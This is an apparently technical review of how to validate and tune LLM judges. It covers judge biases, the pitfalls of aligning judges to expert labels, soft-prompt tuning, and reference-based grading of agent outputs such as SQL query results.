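Providers retire models, so a team that tracks a system for a year or two will probably have to change its judge. To study how this affects the measurements, Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

Newer or larger judges were often no more accurate. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, another set of human comparisons. Only two of 18 single-step upgrades produced a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both went from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on pairwise tasks. The tests had limited power to detect differences that small, since LLMBar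 has only 419 items.

Biases differed more clearly between models. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models'. Adding a fixed piece of harmless padding swayed 55% of the Qwen3 model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. The improvement wasn't steady from one release to the next, and M2.7, the newest, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

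Two judges with the same accuracy can still score a system differently. Each can be right on 80% of a set but wrong about different answers, and if the new judge is less tolerant of padding, a verbose system will lose points when the team switches. The safest response is to have the new judge regrade the stored outputs of earlier versions before comparing those versions with anything new.

Switching to a cheaper kind of judge can bring back biases that seemed to have disappeared. In a comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 LLM judges, and six of the eight almost never changed a verdict when a judgment was repeated. But all eight had a position bias. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the two models derived from Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B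 itself.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

The simplest bias to remedy is position bias, by having the judge read each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two probabilities from each decision model, which removes the bias by construction but doubles the cost. Averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Every prompt in their study also told the judge to ignore the order, but the decision models were still biased.

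The tie rule leaves many pairs undecided when a judge depends heavily on order. DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 53% of its verdicts on summaries, so the rule would count more than half of those pairs as ties. Swapping the order also does not correct other biases. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, it did not improve rankings that elaboration had distorted.

For other biases, the obvious remedy is a stricter prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried five levels of instruction, from a plain request for a preference to a rule that required a tie unless the answers differed in substance. Stricter prompts seemed to work at first. When the cited answer was slightly worse, GPT-5.5 had chosen it in 50.5% of comparisons, and this fell to zero with stricter prompts. The judges still recognised clear errors at least 93% of the time.

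The damage appeared between those extremes. The researchers wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the complete answer, so the citations had not misled them. At the fourth level, which told judges to put correctness first, Claude chose it only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, and nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties. At the strictest level, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time, and Claude and DeepSeek 11% to 15%.

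The strictest prompt is almost an instruction to declare a tie, so its result is unsurprising. The fourth level is more worrying because it resembles instructions that teams use. A team that tested such a prompt only on identical answers and obvious errors would see an improvement, then miss moderate gains and losses in its own system.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the task into two calls. The first turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, its supporting steps and anything missing, without the citations, and the second compares the records. The five judges then chose the complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. This cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call also does part of the judging when it notes what is missing, so the result doesn't show that hiding the citations caused the improvement.

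Length resists correction for a more basic reason. A standard approach fits a model in which the log-odds that answer A beats answer B depend on three things:

log-odds = (quality of A − quality of B) + c·(length of A − length of B) + position effect

Here c is the judge's preference for longer answers. Suppose that a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time in both orders, which is a log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 with no length bias, or the two may be equally good and length bias may account for the whole difference. Every split in between fits equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can separate length bias from quality, because each answer has only one length. Comparisons can separate position bias from quality, because the same answer can appear in both positions.

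A "length-corrected" score depends on an assumption about how length relates to quality, usually that the two are unrelated. Where that is true, the correction works well. In sets built for the purpose, five cheap judges identified 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers with the correction than without it. On the trick questions in LLMBar, where the worse answer is often the longer one, a version fitted with the human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86% in one group.

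When length correlates with quality, the length correction also removes real differences in quality. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people rated longer summaries higher. With the correction, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

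Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. A team can write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions, to measure its length preference directly. Alternatively, the team can collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten trusted verdicts, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, but only about a third of the useful ones did. With forty verdicts, 59% of the useful corrections passed.

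## Studies that adjust a judge to match expert labels

A judge with no detectable bias can still apply a different standard from the experts, for example by requiring more detail to rate an answer as complete. A team can correct this by adjusting the judge, but the order of the steps matters because an adjusted judge can easily agree well with the labels used to adjust it and poorly with new ones.

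### The procedure

1. Experts label a sample of outputs independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's.
2. They discuss their disagreements, rewrite the unclear parts of the rubric, and review all their labels under the new version.
3. The team splits the labels into a tuning part and a held-back part.
4. It revises the judge as often as it likes, using only the tuning part.
5. It measures agreement once, on the held-back part.
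6. It fixes the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and records them.

A team that skips the first step can't tell how much the experts agree with each other. Teams also need to decide in advance which verdict counts as correct when experts disagree, because otherwise they can look at the results and pick the standard that makes the judge look better. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

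The last step matters because even minor settings can change a judge's verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Agreement measured at one temperature may not hold at the other.

### Criteria drift

The second step is needed because people can rarely write a complete rubric in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners built graders for a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, while software generated candidate graders and selected those that best matched the marks.

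People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of those criteria while grading. Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of error, and they reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

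If a grader's criteria drift during labeling, no single rubric may explain all the labels. One participant twice gave an output a bad mark only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Tuning a judge on such labels would fit it to a standard the grader had abandoned.

Some drift improves a rubric, as when a grader adds a criterion for an error nobody had foreseen. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more doubtful, because it may lower the standard to whatever the system produces. The study was also small. The participants were new to the task and had about an hour, so experts who have graded similar work for years may drift less.

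Later researchers have designed their procedures to account for drift. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), four annotators agreed on guidelines, discussed every unclear case, added each decision to the guidelines, and then checked all their scores against the final version. But they kept only one agreed label per text, so their figures don't show how often they would have agreed independently.

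Raters' standards can also shift between rounds of grading. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers used one round of human ratings to tune a system that generates research ideas. They then collected a second round and corrected for changes in the raters' standards before testing whether the system's ideas had improved. They warn that an apparent improvement can vanish after such a correction.

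Agreement between a judge and its experts can fall because the experts have changed how they grade, even if the judge has not changed. To check for this, a team can ask its experts to regrade some old outputs without seeing their earlier labels. If the new labels differ systematically from the old ones, the team needs to revise the stored labels before retuning the judge.

### Tuning and testing on the same labels

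Suppose a team has 100 expert labels and tries 50 versions of a judge prompt, each of which would agree with the experts on 80% of all outputs. If the versions made independent errors, the best would score about 89% on these 100 labels on average, purely by luck. Versions of one prompt tend to make similar errors, but with a correlation of 0.7 between them, the best would still score about 85%. On new outputs, it would be expected to score only 80%, no better than the other versions.

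Held-back labels reveal this only the first time they are used, because a team that revises the prompt after seeing the result and then measures again has begun to tune on those labels too.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* uses an LLM judge to score texts that nine language models wrote from structured facts. The judge scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts. The researchers labelled 540 texts and used them to tune the judge prompt, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. They then froze the prompt and labelled another 108 texts. They measured agreement with a weighted κ, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

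| Judge | Weighted κ, 540 tuning texts | Weighted κ, 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Only DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply. The other judges used the same prompt and did about as well on the new texts as on the first sample, so the new texts weren't harder in general. The most likely explanation is that the prompt had come to fit DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the first sample. However, 108 texts are too few to measure the fall precisely.

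The choice of judge affected the study's main result. The study tested whether models make more mistakes when the facts they are given contradict what they learned in training. The DeepSeek judge's scores were 0.18 points lower for such facts than for true ones, while the Kimi judge's were 0.05 points lower.

Even Kimi was more lenient toward texts about true facts. It scored them 0.35 points higher than the annotators did, but scored texts about false ones only 0.16 points higher. The researchers note that this difference is several times larger than the effect they were trying to measure. This is another reason to measure a judge's errors separately for each version of a system.

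Random variation between runs can also make a revised judge prompt look better than it is. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and an AI agent revised a judge prompt about 50 times, and κ with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But κ could differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. If that is roughly the full range of the variation, the best-scoring of 50 equally good prompts would appear about 0.07 better than it was. Chance could therefore explain part of the 0.18 gain but probably not most of it. The researchers tested one change at a time, tried revisions on additional items, and rejected edits that produced the right verdict for the wrong reason.

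### Clearer criteria and simpler scales

The simplest adjustment is to make the rubric clearer. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), nine experts and several LLM judges checked 303 reports by research agents against criteria that experts had written. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised the judges' agreement with the experts by 1 to 4 points on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria instead, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. The researchers suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. A team that lets a model rewrite its rubric should have the experts approve the new wording.

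Many teams also replace graded scores with a pass or fail, but the experimental support for this is weaker than it looks. *ResearchRubrics* let judges mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57. Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76. Merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them, so much of this gain may not reflect better judging.

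*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) recommends keeping three levels, because converting its judges' verdicts to two levels produced a ranking almost unrelated to the original. However, the conversion counted every middle verdict as correct, which favored the judges that gave the most middle verdicts. In both studies, the researchers converted the verdicts after the judges had given them, so neither study establishes how well a judge does when asked for a plain pass or fail.

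In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the judges' scores were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale, but the best scale differed between benchmarks. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared numeric ranges rather than numbers of levels. It did not test pass/fail grading. The better argument for pass/fail grading is that a team needs two-way verdicts to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

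### Labelled examples and automatic optimisation

A team can also put examples of expert grading into the judge's prompt. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 labelled answers, drawing examples from 20 and testing on the other 10. An alignment score based on the average gap between the judge's marks and the human marks rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Keeping the test answers separate from the examples was sound, but ten answers are too few to show that the gain was real. Disagreements on completeness, one of the qualities graded, fell only from seven to five.

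Examples can also come from the same test case. In *Xpertbench* (2026), the judge sees one earlier answer to the task with the experts' scores and reasons, which worked better than judging without an example. The method suits a gold set because experts grade one answer per case and the team can reuse that graded answer for every version of the agent.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) used a similar method, giving four judges human annotations of two other responses to the same case. Every pair of judges then agreed more often. Higher agreement alone is weak evidence that the judges improved, since the same annotations could lead all four to make the same mistake.

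Software can search for good instructions and examples. In *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms*, Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4o as the judge, on 1,500 answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a document. They used 750 answers for training, 375 for choosing settings and 375 for the final test.

A plain prompt matched the human labels on 80.9% of the test answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 82.1%. An optimiser that searches over prompt wordings also reached 82.1%. Adding examples without a search gave 81.6%, while searching for the best set of examples gave 84.0% to 85.6%. Tuning instructions and examples together gave the top result, 85.9%, one answer ahead of the runner-up. Choosing good examples seems to have helped more than rewording the instructions. The judge was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024,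 and newer judges may gain less.

### Soft-prompt tuning

If prompting isn't enough, a team can train the judge. Full fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Sarmah and colleagues didn't test it, but they expect it to be more robust on narrow tasks, though it would need many labels and sometimes overfit. Soft-prompt tuning is lighter and leaves the weights unchanged.

A language model converts each piece of text in its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A soft prompt consists of extra embeddings, placed before the text, that don't correspond to any words. If p₁ to p_m are these extra embeddings and e₁ to e_n those of the rubric and the answer, the model receives

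(p₁, …, p_m, e₁, …, e_n)

During training, the model predicts a score for each labelled answer, and an algorithm adjusts only the extra embeddings, p₁ to p_m, to make the human score more probable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each come to about 131,000 trained numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, applied the method to four small open models. They trained on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots and tested on 1,941. Three people had each rated the replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. With a short rubric, some judges did far worse than chance. Soft prompts improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and quality. For example, Krippendorff's α for the smallest Qwen model rose from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity.

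Some of this improvement came from correcting basic errors. Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted the toxicity scale, and reversing its scores alone would have raised α from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving it the longer guideline written for the human annotators raised α to 0.64 without using any labels. The soft prompt, trained on nearly ten thousand labels, raised it to about 0.75.

Janusko and colleagues trained each soft prompt from two starting points and reported whichever result was better on the test set, which is a mild form of tuning on the test labels. This can't have mattered much for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose results barely varied, but it may have inflated the results for the less stable Llama 3.2 1B. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B beat two hosted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. However, the hosted judges received only the short rubric, and the untuned models had performed very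 badly with it.

The toxicity training partly carried over to ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 texts, where the best tuned judge reached an α of 0.62. The researchers didn't compare soft prompts with other light training methods, such as LoRA.

A team can use soft prompts only with models whose weights it can access, and should expect to train a new one when it changes the model. Experts can't check a soft prompt's criteria by reading it, because it consists of numbers. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly better when the researchers removed the written rubric, which left its grading standard in those numbers.

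The table gives one result for each kind of adjustment. The measures differ, so only the before and after figures within a row are comparable.

| Adjustment | Source | Labels for tuning | Test data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples in each criterion | *ResearchRubrics* | – | 303 reports | Macro F1 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Longer guideline | Janusko and colleagues | – | 1,941 replies | α, Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity | −0.54 | 0.64 |
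| Labelled examples | *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* | 20 | 10 answers | Alignment score | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Automatic optimisation | Sarmah and colleagues | 1,125 | 375 answers | Raw agreement | 80.9% | 85.9% |
| Soft prompt | Janusko and colleagues | 9,615 | 1,941 replies | α, Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity | −0.54 | 0.75 |

On this evidence, a team should start with a clear guideline and a few examples. Both are cheap, and experts can check them.

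### Which outputs to label, and how many

A random sample is the safest choice because the formulas for corrected scores and their confidence intervals assume one, but it may contain very few failures. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked its judge on 105 responses from five recent models, which the researchers selected before seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the researchers in 102 cases about whether the response contained a faithful description. But it had passed all 105 responses, including the three inaccurate ones, so κ was 0. Three failures are too few to estimate specificity well, since even a judge that catches half of all errors would miss all three one time in eight.

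Experts can find more failures by labelling extra outputs that the judge has failed, but this distorts the measured error rates. In the running example, the judge passes 78% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. If experts label 50 passes and 50 fails, they will find about 46 correct answers among the passes and 18 among the fails. The apparent sensitivity is 46/64, or 0.72, and the apparent specificity is 32/36, or 0.89. A team would conclude that its judge was strict when it is lenient. To recover the true rates, the team has to weight each labelled pass by 78/50 and each labelled fail by 22/50.

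*Metric Match*, published in June 2026, offers another way to choose. Its aim is to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with those of experts, using only 5 to 50 expert labels:

1. The judge and several other language models score every output.
2. The software calculates the judge's average correlation with the other models on the full set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can label, and repeats the calculation on each.
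4. It picks the subset whose result is closest to that for the full set, and the experts label that one.

The researchers tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical dataset, it saved 25 of 50 labels, or $1,042 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

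A single team is less certain to benefit, because the method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. The average gain probably comes from occasionally avoiding a very unrepresentative sample. With 50 labels, the method beat random selection in fewer than half of the trials on two of the four measures, including Krippendorff's α, so it is most useful when experts can label only a handful of outputs. The selected subset is also not a random sample, which makes it unsuitable for the score corrections described earlier.

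The number of held-back labels a team needs depends on the size of the improvement it wants to detect. Suppose a revision corrects 10% of the judge's verdicts but makes another 4% wrong, raising agreement from 80% to 86%. The team needs about 300 held-back labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A reliable estimate of specificity can require many more. A team can start on the rubric with far fewer labels, and one participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested that everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria.

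### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Norman and colleagues turned the results of their 21-judge study into a short list of checks, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. Before using a judge, a team should:

1. report κ or Krippendorff's α next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure;
2. have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and report its position bias;
3. repeat the grading at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off;
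4. test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness;
5. if test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The study supports the general advice better than it supports the specific numbers. Judges' rankings changed greatly between benchmarks, which is a good reason to use more than one benchmark. But the study doesn't show that two are enough, and the researchers didn't test how many repetitions a team needs.

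The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.10 come from a hypothesis the researchers wrote down before testing the newest models, which was that at least one judge would exceed both values. Two judges did, but that doesn't show that judges become unsafe at those values.

It is also unclear what a position bias of 0.10 means, because the reported values don't seem to match the published definition. It could mean that the first answer wins 60% of comparisons, or 55%. The fifth check applies only when reliability is above 0.95, so a judge with a reliability of 0.94 could have the same position bias without triggering it.

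The protocol sets no minimum for κ and doesn't require expert labels from the team's own task. It is useful for screening judges, but a team still needs the six-step procedure to find out whether the judge it chooses agrees with its experts.

### When to check the judge again

A team should repeat the held-back measurement whenever it changes the judge's model, prompt or settings, since the changed judge can have different biases even if it is equally accurate. The team may also need to repeat it when it has changed nothing, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, as Norman and colleagues warn. To detect such updates, the team can have the judge regrade a fixed set of stored outputs every month or so. If more verdicts change between these regradings than between two gradings on the same day, the judge has probably changed.

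Stored outputs can't show how the judge handles a new version of the system, so testing that still requires new expert labels. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* labelled its 105 responses to find out whether a judge chosen for older models still worked on newer ones. It labelled another 21 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Judges should also be checked on new kinds of input. In a study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators fell from a κ of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the medical concepts it was validating.

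If the experts change their criteria, the team needs to collect new labels and measure the judge again. If any of these checks leads the team to revise the judge, the labels that exposed the problem become tuning labels, and the team needs new ones for the next measurement.

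## Grading by semantic equivalence and how it is validated

Labelled examples and soft prompts bring a judge's standard closer to the experts'. A team can also leave the judge less to decide by using reference-based grading. The judge then checks only whether an output is semantically equivalent to the expert's reference answer, that is, whether it has the same meaning regardless of wording or format.

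The results of Chandak and colleagues suggest that equivalence is usually easier to judge than correctness. A judge grading an answer about a drug interaction has to know pharmacology unless it is given a reference answer, in which case it only has to notice whether the two answers differ in meaning.

### From a gold set to a score

A judge can compare a number or a name with its reference directly. An agent's report contains many claims, some right and some wrong, so it's better to grade it in pieces:

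1. Experts write the gold set. For each test case, they list the findings that a correct report should contain.
2. The team runs the agent on every case and stores the reports.
3. A language model splits each report into separate claims.
4. The judge compares the claims with the expected findings and decides which pairs mean the same.
5. Ordinary code counts the matches and calculates a score for the case.
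6. The code combines the scores of all cases.

Suppose that an agent has to explain why a retailer's online sales fell. The expert listed five findings, and the agent reported six.

| Expected finding | Reported finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell 12% in March | March sales were down 12.1% | Match |
| Most of the fall was in Germany | Germany accounts for most of the decline | Match |
| The mobile checkout failed from 9 to 13 March | Phone users couldn't pay for five days in March | Match |
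| The return rate did not change | Returns stayed level | Match |
| The company cut its advertising by a third | – | Missed |
| – | A competitor started a discount campaign | Extra |
| – | The average order grew by 2% | Extra |

Recall is the share of expected findings that the agent reported, here 4/5 = 0.80. Precision is the share of reported findings that match an expected one, here 4/6 ≈ 0.67. A team needs both measures because an agent could raise its recall by reporting every finding it can generate.

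The scores depend on how the model splits the report. If it divides the first claim into "sales fell in March" and "the fall was 12.1%", the report has seven claims and precision drops to 4/7, or 0.57, although the agent wrote the same text. The splitting model and its prompt therefore need to stay the same across versions, like the judge.

Each claim should also count only once. Suppose the judge wrongly treats two different statements as equivalent 2% of the time. The judge compares the missed advertising cut with six claims, so the chance of at least one false match is about 11%. Excluding the four claims that have already been correctly matched leaves two, and the chance falls to about 4%.

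Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, enforce this rule with a standard assignment algorithm. If S_ij is the similarity between reported answer i and expected answer j, the algorithm finds the set of pairs M with the highest total

Σ S_ij, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

where M may use each answer at most once. Dividing the total by the number of expected answers gives recall, and dividing it by the number of reported answers gives precision.

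The same formula works for partial matches. The agent's claim about the checkout leaves out the exact dates, so a strict expert might give it half credit. S is then 0.5 for that pair, recall falls to 3.5/5 = 0.70, and precision falls to 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58. Either full or half credit is acceptable, but the experts have to agree on which to use before anyone compares two versions.

The last step also involves a choice between averaging recall across cases and pooling their findings. Suppose the gold set has one more case, with a single expected finding that the agent missed. Averaging the recall of the two cases gives 40%, while pooling all six expected findings gives 67%. Averaging weights every case equally, while pooling gives more weight to cases with more expected findings.

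Some teams want a pass or fail for each case, which requires a cut-off. The sales report would fail if the cut-off were every expected finding but pass if it were 80% of them. The team should choose the cut-off using its tuning labels, for the same reason that it uses them to tune the judge's prompt.

Experts can validate each step separately. They can check whether the splitter dropped or altered any claims, and label a sample of claim–finding pairs as same or different to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If they compared only the final scores with their own verdicts, they could detect an error but not tell which step caused it.

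### What a tolerance rule decides

The judge's instructions still have to specify how closely an answer must match the reference. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert-written science problems from OpenAI, is a good example. Its olympiad problems have short reference answers, and the judge, GPT-5, must accept any equivalent answer. The instructions allow "a numerical number within 1 decimal place rounding of the reference answer" (for example, 6.69 and 6.7), as well as equivalent algebraic expressions, alternative names of compounds and different units.

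The table shows how the instruction applies to some cases. The algebraic reference comes from one of the benchmark's physics problems, and the last three rows are hypothetical.

| Reference answer | Output | Verdict under the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 6.69 | Correct |
| −R[1 + (5/12)α] | −R − (5/12)αR | Correct |
| 3 km | 3,000 m | Correct |
| 6.7 | 6.9 | Incorrect |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | Unclear |

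In the last row, both numbers round to 0.0, so a judge applying the rule literally would accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of four. A sensible judge might reject it, but two judges could easily disagree. For a reference of 1,234,567.89, the same rule would require far more accuracy than most people need.

Wang and colleagues avoid many doubtful cases by having experts write each physics or chemistry olympiad problem so that it asks for a single number or expression, defines every variable in the answer, and names the unit if there is one. A company that writes its own gold set can do the same, and can also record a tolerance for each reference answer instead of applying one rule to all of them.

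### Errors that a reference answer leaves or creates

If a reference answer is wrong, a perfect judge of equivalence will fail every correct output. If 10% of the references are wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores 90%. A new version of the system can lose points by correcting a mistake that the old version shared with the reference.

Letting a judge overrule the expert's reference brings back the errors the reference was meant to prevent, even though a judge with enough knowledge might notice a bad reference. For its research problems, *FrontierScience* tells the judge to follow the rubric even if it believes the rubric is wrong. This makes the verdicts more predictable and leaves the responsibility with the experts. At least one other expert therefore reviewed each olympiad problem, and at least two reviewed each research problem. If the writer and a reviewer couldn't agree,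 the team discarded the problem.

Software can help with such reviews. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes an agent that looks for mistakes in a database benchmark. The agent found 138 of the 161 faulty cases that a team of experts had reported, and overall it found 41.6% more faulty cases than they did. Another approach, which takes less effort, is to have experts recheck the cases where several versions of a system agree with each other but not with the reference.

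Some questions have more than one right answer. Saparina and Lapata discuss a request to a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and the two readings produce different lists. If the gold set contained only one list, the judge would mark the other wrong. The experts should list every valid answer and say whether an output must give all of them or just one. If one is enough, the judge can compare the output with each valid answer and keep the best match.

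A judge can easily miss extra false claims. If it is told to check only whether the output contains the reference answer, it will pass a report that has the right answer and three false claims. Measuring precision would catch the false claims, but it also penalises true claims that are missing from the reference. In the sales example, the average order may really have grown by 2%, in which case the agent's precision should be 5/6.

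The judge needs other evidence to separate true additions from false ones. *BADGER* (Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from the analytics company Merkle, uses a model to split the agent's answer into claims and check whether the data the agent retrieved supports each one. An answer counts as faithful if at least 80% of its claims have support, so it can pass with one unsupported claim in five. A team would probably want a stricter limit for a medical or financial report.

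### Why comparing result tables fails

Database agents offer the most detailed evidence on grading by equivalence. Such an agent translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual test, execution accuracy, runs the agent's query and an expert's reference query and checks whether they return the same table. Two very different queries can return the same table, so the agent's query doesn't have to match the reference's wording. The test still accepts some wrong queries and rejects some correct ones.

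*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with the question of which student scored highest. The reference query returns one name, Emily Carter.

- A query that considers only students under 19 also returns Emily Carter, because the database happens to contain nobody older. It passes, but would give a wrong answer as soon as an older student with a higher score enrolled.
- A query that returns the surname before the first name fails, although the question says nothing about the order.
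- A query that returns two students who share the highest score fails, because the reference query cuts the list after one name. Here the reference is at fault.

They then measured how often this happens. Three SQL experts examined 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, a widely used benchmark. The experts rejected 21 of the 100 queries that returned the same table as the reference and accepted 17 of the 100 that returned a different one. That gives a κ of 0.62 between execution accuracy and the experts.

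In companies, equivalent tables differ in more ways. Serrao and colleagues list three common problems:

- **Column names.** One query labels a column "revenue" and another labels the same numbers "total_revenue".
- **Rounding.** A reference of $1,234,567.89 doesn't equal an output of $1,234,568, though hardly any manager would care.
- **Row order.** Unless a query specifies an order, the database may return the rows in any order.

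A programmer could write rules for rounding and row order. Column names are harder because no fixed rule can list every name an agent might choose, so a language model helps with these.

### BADGER: a model aligns the columns and code scores the cells

The method Serrao and colleagues developed for BADGER uses the model only for the part of grading that requires understanding. The model receives the question, both queries and up to 100 rows of each table. It matches the corresponding columns, picks out the column that identifies a row (such as a customer number), and classifies each column as numbers, dates or text. It can also recommend a numerical tolerance.

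Fixed code does the rest. It renames the agent's columns, pairs the rows by their identifying column, and compares the tables cell by cell. Text has to be identical apart from capitals and surrounding spaces, and dates have to refer to the same day. Two numbers g and p match if

|g − p| / max(|g|, |p|) ≤ δ

where δ is 0.01 unless the model recommends another value. A row's score is the share of its cells that match, and a row that appears in only one table scores 0. The average over all rows is the score of the query.

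A relative tolerance of 1% works well for revenue, where it accepts the rounded $1,234,568, but badly for numbers that are really labels, such as years and customer numbers. If the model classifies a column of years as numeric, 2024 matches 2025 because they differ by only 0.05%. Customer numbers 10452 and 10453 would match for the same reason. The code can therefore give the same wrong score every time if the model has misclassified a column.

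The method is also weak when no column identifies the rows. The code pairs each reference row with the most similar row in the agent's table and averages over the pairs. Missing rows don't lower this average, although the code reports their number separately. A table with one correct row out of ten could score 1.0, so a team needs both figures to judge the result.

Serrao and colleagues validated the method on 150 questions from two live client systems, one in financial services and one in retail. Three senior data specialists from Merkle independently passed or failed each answer, and the majority decided. They were unanimous on 82% of the answers, with a Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two raters) of 0.75. The table compares the graders with the majority verdict. The experts passed 61% of the answers, and the shares in the last column are derived from the published error rates.

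| Grader | κ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADGER, model and code | 0.72 | 82% | 93% | 53% |
| BADGER, model alone | 0.62 | 99% | 59% | 77% |
| BIRD | 0.40 | 54% | 90% | 37% |
| RAGAS | 0.37 | 58% | 83% | 42% |
| IBM EvalAssist | 0.36 | 58% | 81% | 43% |
| Defog | 0.35 | 54% | 84% | 39% |
| Dr. Spider | 0.24 | 98% | 22% | 90% |
| Spider 2.0 | 0.21 | 26% | 100% | 16% |

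The combined method had a κ of 0.717, with a 95% interval from 0.600 to 0.822, and clearly outperformed all six rival methods. Most rivals rejected over 40% of the answers the experts accepted. The Spider 2.0 comparison, which requires an exact match, rejected almost three quarters of them. A company that used it would have concluded that its agent was right 16% of the time instead of 61%.

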